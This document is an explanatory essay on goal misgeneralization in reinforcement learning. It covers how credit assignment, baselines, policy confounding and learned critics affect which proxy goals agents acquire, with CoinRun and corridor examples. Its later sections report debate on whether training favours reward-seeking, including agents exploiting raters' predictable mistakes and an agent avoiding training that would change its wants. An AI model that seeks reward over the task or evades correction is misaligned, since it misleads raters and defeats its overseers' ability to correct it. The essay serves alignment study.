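Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this for returns between 0 and 1. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training situations in which pursuing the proxy can substantially reduce the agent's reward, and suppose the proxy is harmless in the rest. If training only guarantees a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then it may produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. For instance, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, going to the corner every time lowers the average return by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best return might produce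 this policy. They prove that this can happen but don't estimate how often it will.

Better credit could matter here, because it makes a rare signal easier to detect. Suppose an agent starts each level by choosing, with equal probability, to head for the coin or for the end. In 98% of levels they are in the same place, and the agent gets there alive 90% of the time. In the other 2%, heading for the coin succeeds 90% of the time and heading for the end earns nothing. With a reward of 1 for success, the average update favours the coin under every rule below. The last column gives the number of episodes after which that average is as large as its standard error:

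| Amount subtracted from the reward | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11,000 |
| The average reward | 1,200 |
| The average of what both choices would earn in the same level with the same luck | 55 |

The counterfactual comparison gives exactly zero in levels where the coin is at the end, so the choice between getting the coin and reaching the end depends only on levels where the coin is somewhere else. Without such levels, the comparison could not distinguish the two goals, however many episodes were used.

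This calculation treats the choice of goal as a single action. A real agent chooses one movement at a time, and its network has to connect credit from a few odd levels to the sight of a coin. Langosco and colleagues' experiments suggest that ordinary PPO can sometimes manage this, as when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, but not always, as in their maze experiment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success by changing the training data, using methods that find the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return.

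### Habits that form from noisy credit

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) reports one of the few experiments that vary credit assignment and then examine what the policy relies on. In one of its three small environments, an agent has to fetch a key from one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. In training, it always starts near the key. Once it has learned the route, it always has the key when it nears the door, so it can head for the door from that part of the corridor without checking for the key. If it then starts next to the door without the key, it still tries to open the door.

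Suau compared agents whose credit was the estimated return of an action (its Q-value) with agents whose credit was the advantage. The Q-value agents failed when they started away from their usual route. The advantage agents did much better, and their networks relied more on the key.

The two kinds of credit have the same exact gradient, so the difference must come from learning on limited samples. Suppose the network has stopped using the key as an input, and the agent has the key on 95% of its visits to the area near the door. Ignoring the small cost of each step, heading for the door earns 1 with the key and 0 without it. The network's estimate of the average return there is 0.95, which gives these credits:

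| Heading for the door | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| With the key | 1 | +0.05 |
| Without the key | 0 | −0.95 |

With Q-values, every successful trip reinforces the habit at full strength, and a failed trip does nothing to weaken it. With advantages, successes hardly reinforce it once they are expected, while a rare failure weakens it strongly. In general, the advantage of a situation and action that make up a share $P$ of the cases the network treats as alike is

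$$A = (1-P)\,\big(Q - \bar Q_{\text{others}}\big),$$

where $\bar Q_{\text{others}}$ is the average return in the remaining cases. The more routine a case is, the less credit it gets. Suau connects this to the committal updates that Chung and colleagues found with low baselines.

The experiment is good evidence that a credit method can affect which features a policy uses. It is consistent with the identical-credit argument, because an agent that is still exploring sometimes reaches the door without the key, and those visits separate the two features. CoinRun's training levels had nothing comparable, and its agents acquired the proxy even though they were trained with PPO, which uses advantages. Q-values are also a weak comparison for advantages, because most current methods subtract some kind of baseline. Suau also found that batch size and advantage normalisation affected the learned features.

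### Situations that the agent's own policy removes

An agent's policy affects which situations the agent sees, so a goal and a proxy that differ early in training can coincide later. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this *policy confounding*. In its example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The agent learns to take the upper path after one signal and the lower path after the other. It can then infer the correct goal from its position and forget the signal. When the experimenters added a patch of ice that made the agent slip from one path to the other, it could no longer choose the right goal and its return fell sharply. These agents also used PPO, so learning from advantages does not always prevent such habits.

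A credit method could influence the acquired goal by changing how soon the policy settles. A learner that settles early stops visiting situations where the signal and the path indicate different goals. Actually running counterfactual actions might bring some of those situations back. If the algorithm resets the agent to the start, sends it along the "wrong" path and trains the policy on what follows, position alone no longer predicts the right goal. For this to work, the alternatives must include actions the current policy has nearly stopped taking. This is an inference from how the methods work. The benefit would come from the added data, whether or not credit assignment improved.

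As an agent becomes more skilled, it can also create a situation where pursuing a proxy no longer achieves the intended goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees in a grid world where trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent first learned to chop indiscriminately and wiped out the trees, so it got no reward until they grew back. With more training, it learned to chop only when more than six trees were left. It could learn from its mistake only because the trees were able to grow back.

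### Critics with proxies of their own

Many credit assignment methods rely on a learned model, which can acquire a proxy just as the policy can. Langosco and colleagues tested for this in the CoinRun critic by comparing its predictions of future reward for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

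They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, so a policy that followed the critic would have stopped there. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The policy had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall, even though the two shared most of their early layers and trained on the same levels.

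This is direct evidence that a better critic would not be enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. A policy does not simply adopt the goal implicit in its critic's predictions, and Langosco and colleagues note that the policy could misgeneralize even if the critic had learned the true values.

A hindsight model that detects the corner but not the cheese has a similar weakness. It does no harm while the cheese is always in the corner, but it may waste the rare episodes in which the cheese is elsewhere, which are the evidence that better credit assignment is supposed to use.

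### Does reward reinforce the reasons for an action?

The identical-credit argument depends on the assumption that credit is assigned to actions in situations. If credit were assigned to the reasons behind an action, a better credit assignment method might be able to reinforce "because the coin is there" without reinforcing "because the wall is there".

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that trained agents generally will not care mainly about reward, because reward strengthens some of a policy's computations. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever makes the robot recognise rubbish and pick it up. Thoughts about the button played no part in that behaviour, so the robot does not come to want the button pressed.

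The essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that led to it. In November 2022 Turner withdrew that description as not true in general, and the essay now describes reward as making certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The two-feature policy shows why the correction was needed. Both of its weights start at zero, so neither the coin nor the wall caused the agent's first step to the right, but the reward strengthens both weights. The update changes any weight that can make the action more likely, even if that weight had no effect on the original choice.

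The corrected view fits the identical-credit argument well. Turner points out that if the goal is the only red object in training, selecting agents for high reward selects equally strongly for reaching red objects. The same reasoning applies to reward as a possible goal, since getting the reward and completing the task normally happen together.

Some critics think training does favour reward-seeking. In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano argues that a policy that understands the world well will tend to do better by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should select for this over time. Lukas Finnveden adds that the two goals favour different actions whenever the reward is slightly off. If human raters make predictable mistakes, an agent can nearly always score a little higher by working out what they will like. In that case,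 more accurate credit would strengthen reward-seeking.

Steve Byrnes replies that an agent may come to want task completion before it meets such cases. If it also understands its own training, it may avoid the experiences that would change what it wants. Turner has since limited the essay's thesis to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. *When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that the thesis fails even for these methods because of meta-learning, in which training produces a policy that learns as it acts.

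These disagreements are hard to settle by watching agents in training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that training could strongly reinforce the behavior of an agent that seeks reward, one with a collection of context-dependent habits, or one with almost any long-term goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that avoids unnecessary reasoning about means and ends.

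More varied training, the remedy that worked in CoinRun, may not stop an agent from learning to pursue reward itself. Moving the coin separates it from the wall but not from the reward, because getting the coin earns the reward in every level. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which training on diverse environments can favour patterns that work in all of them, such as reward-seeking, if what the agent learns in one environment carries over to others. Turner's definition of a reward optimiser suggests a more direct test, in which the agent must choose between completing the task without reward and getting the reward without completing the task.
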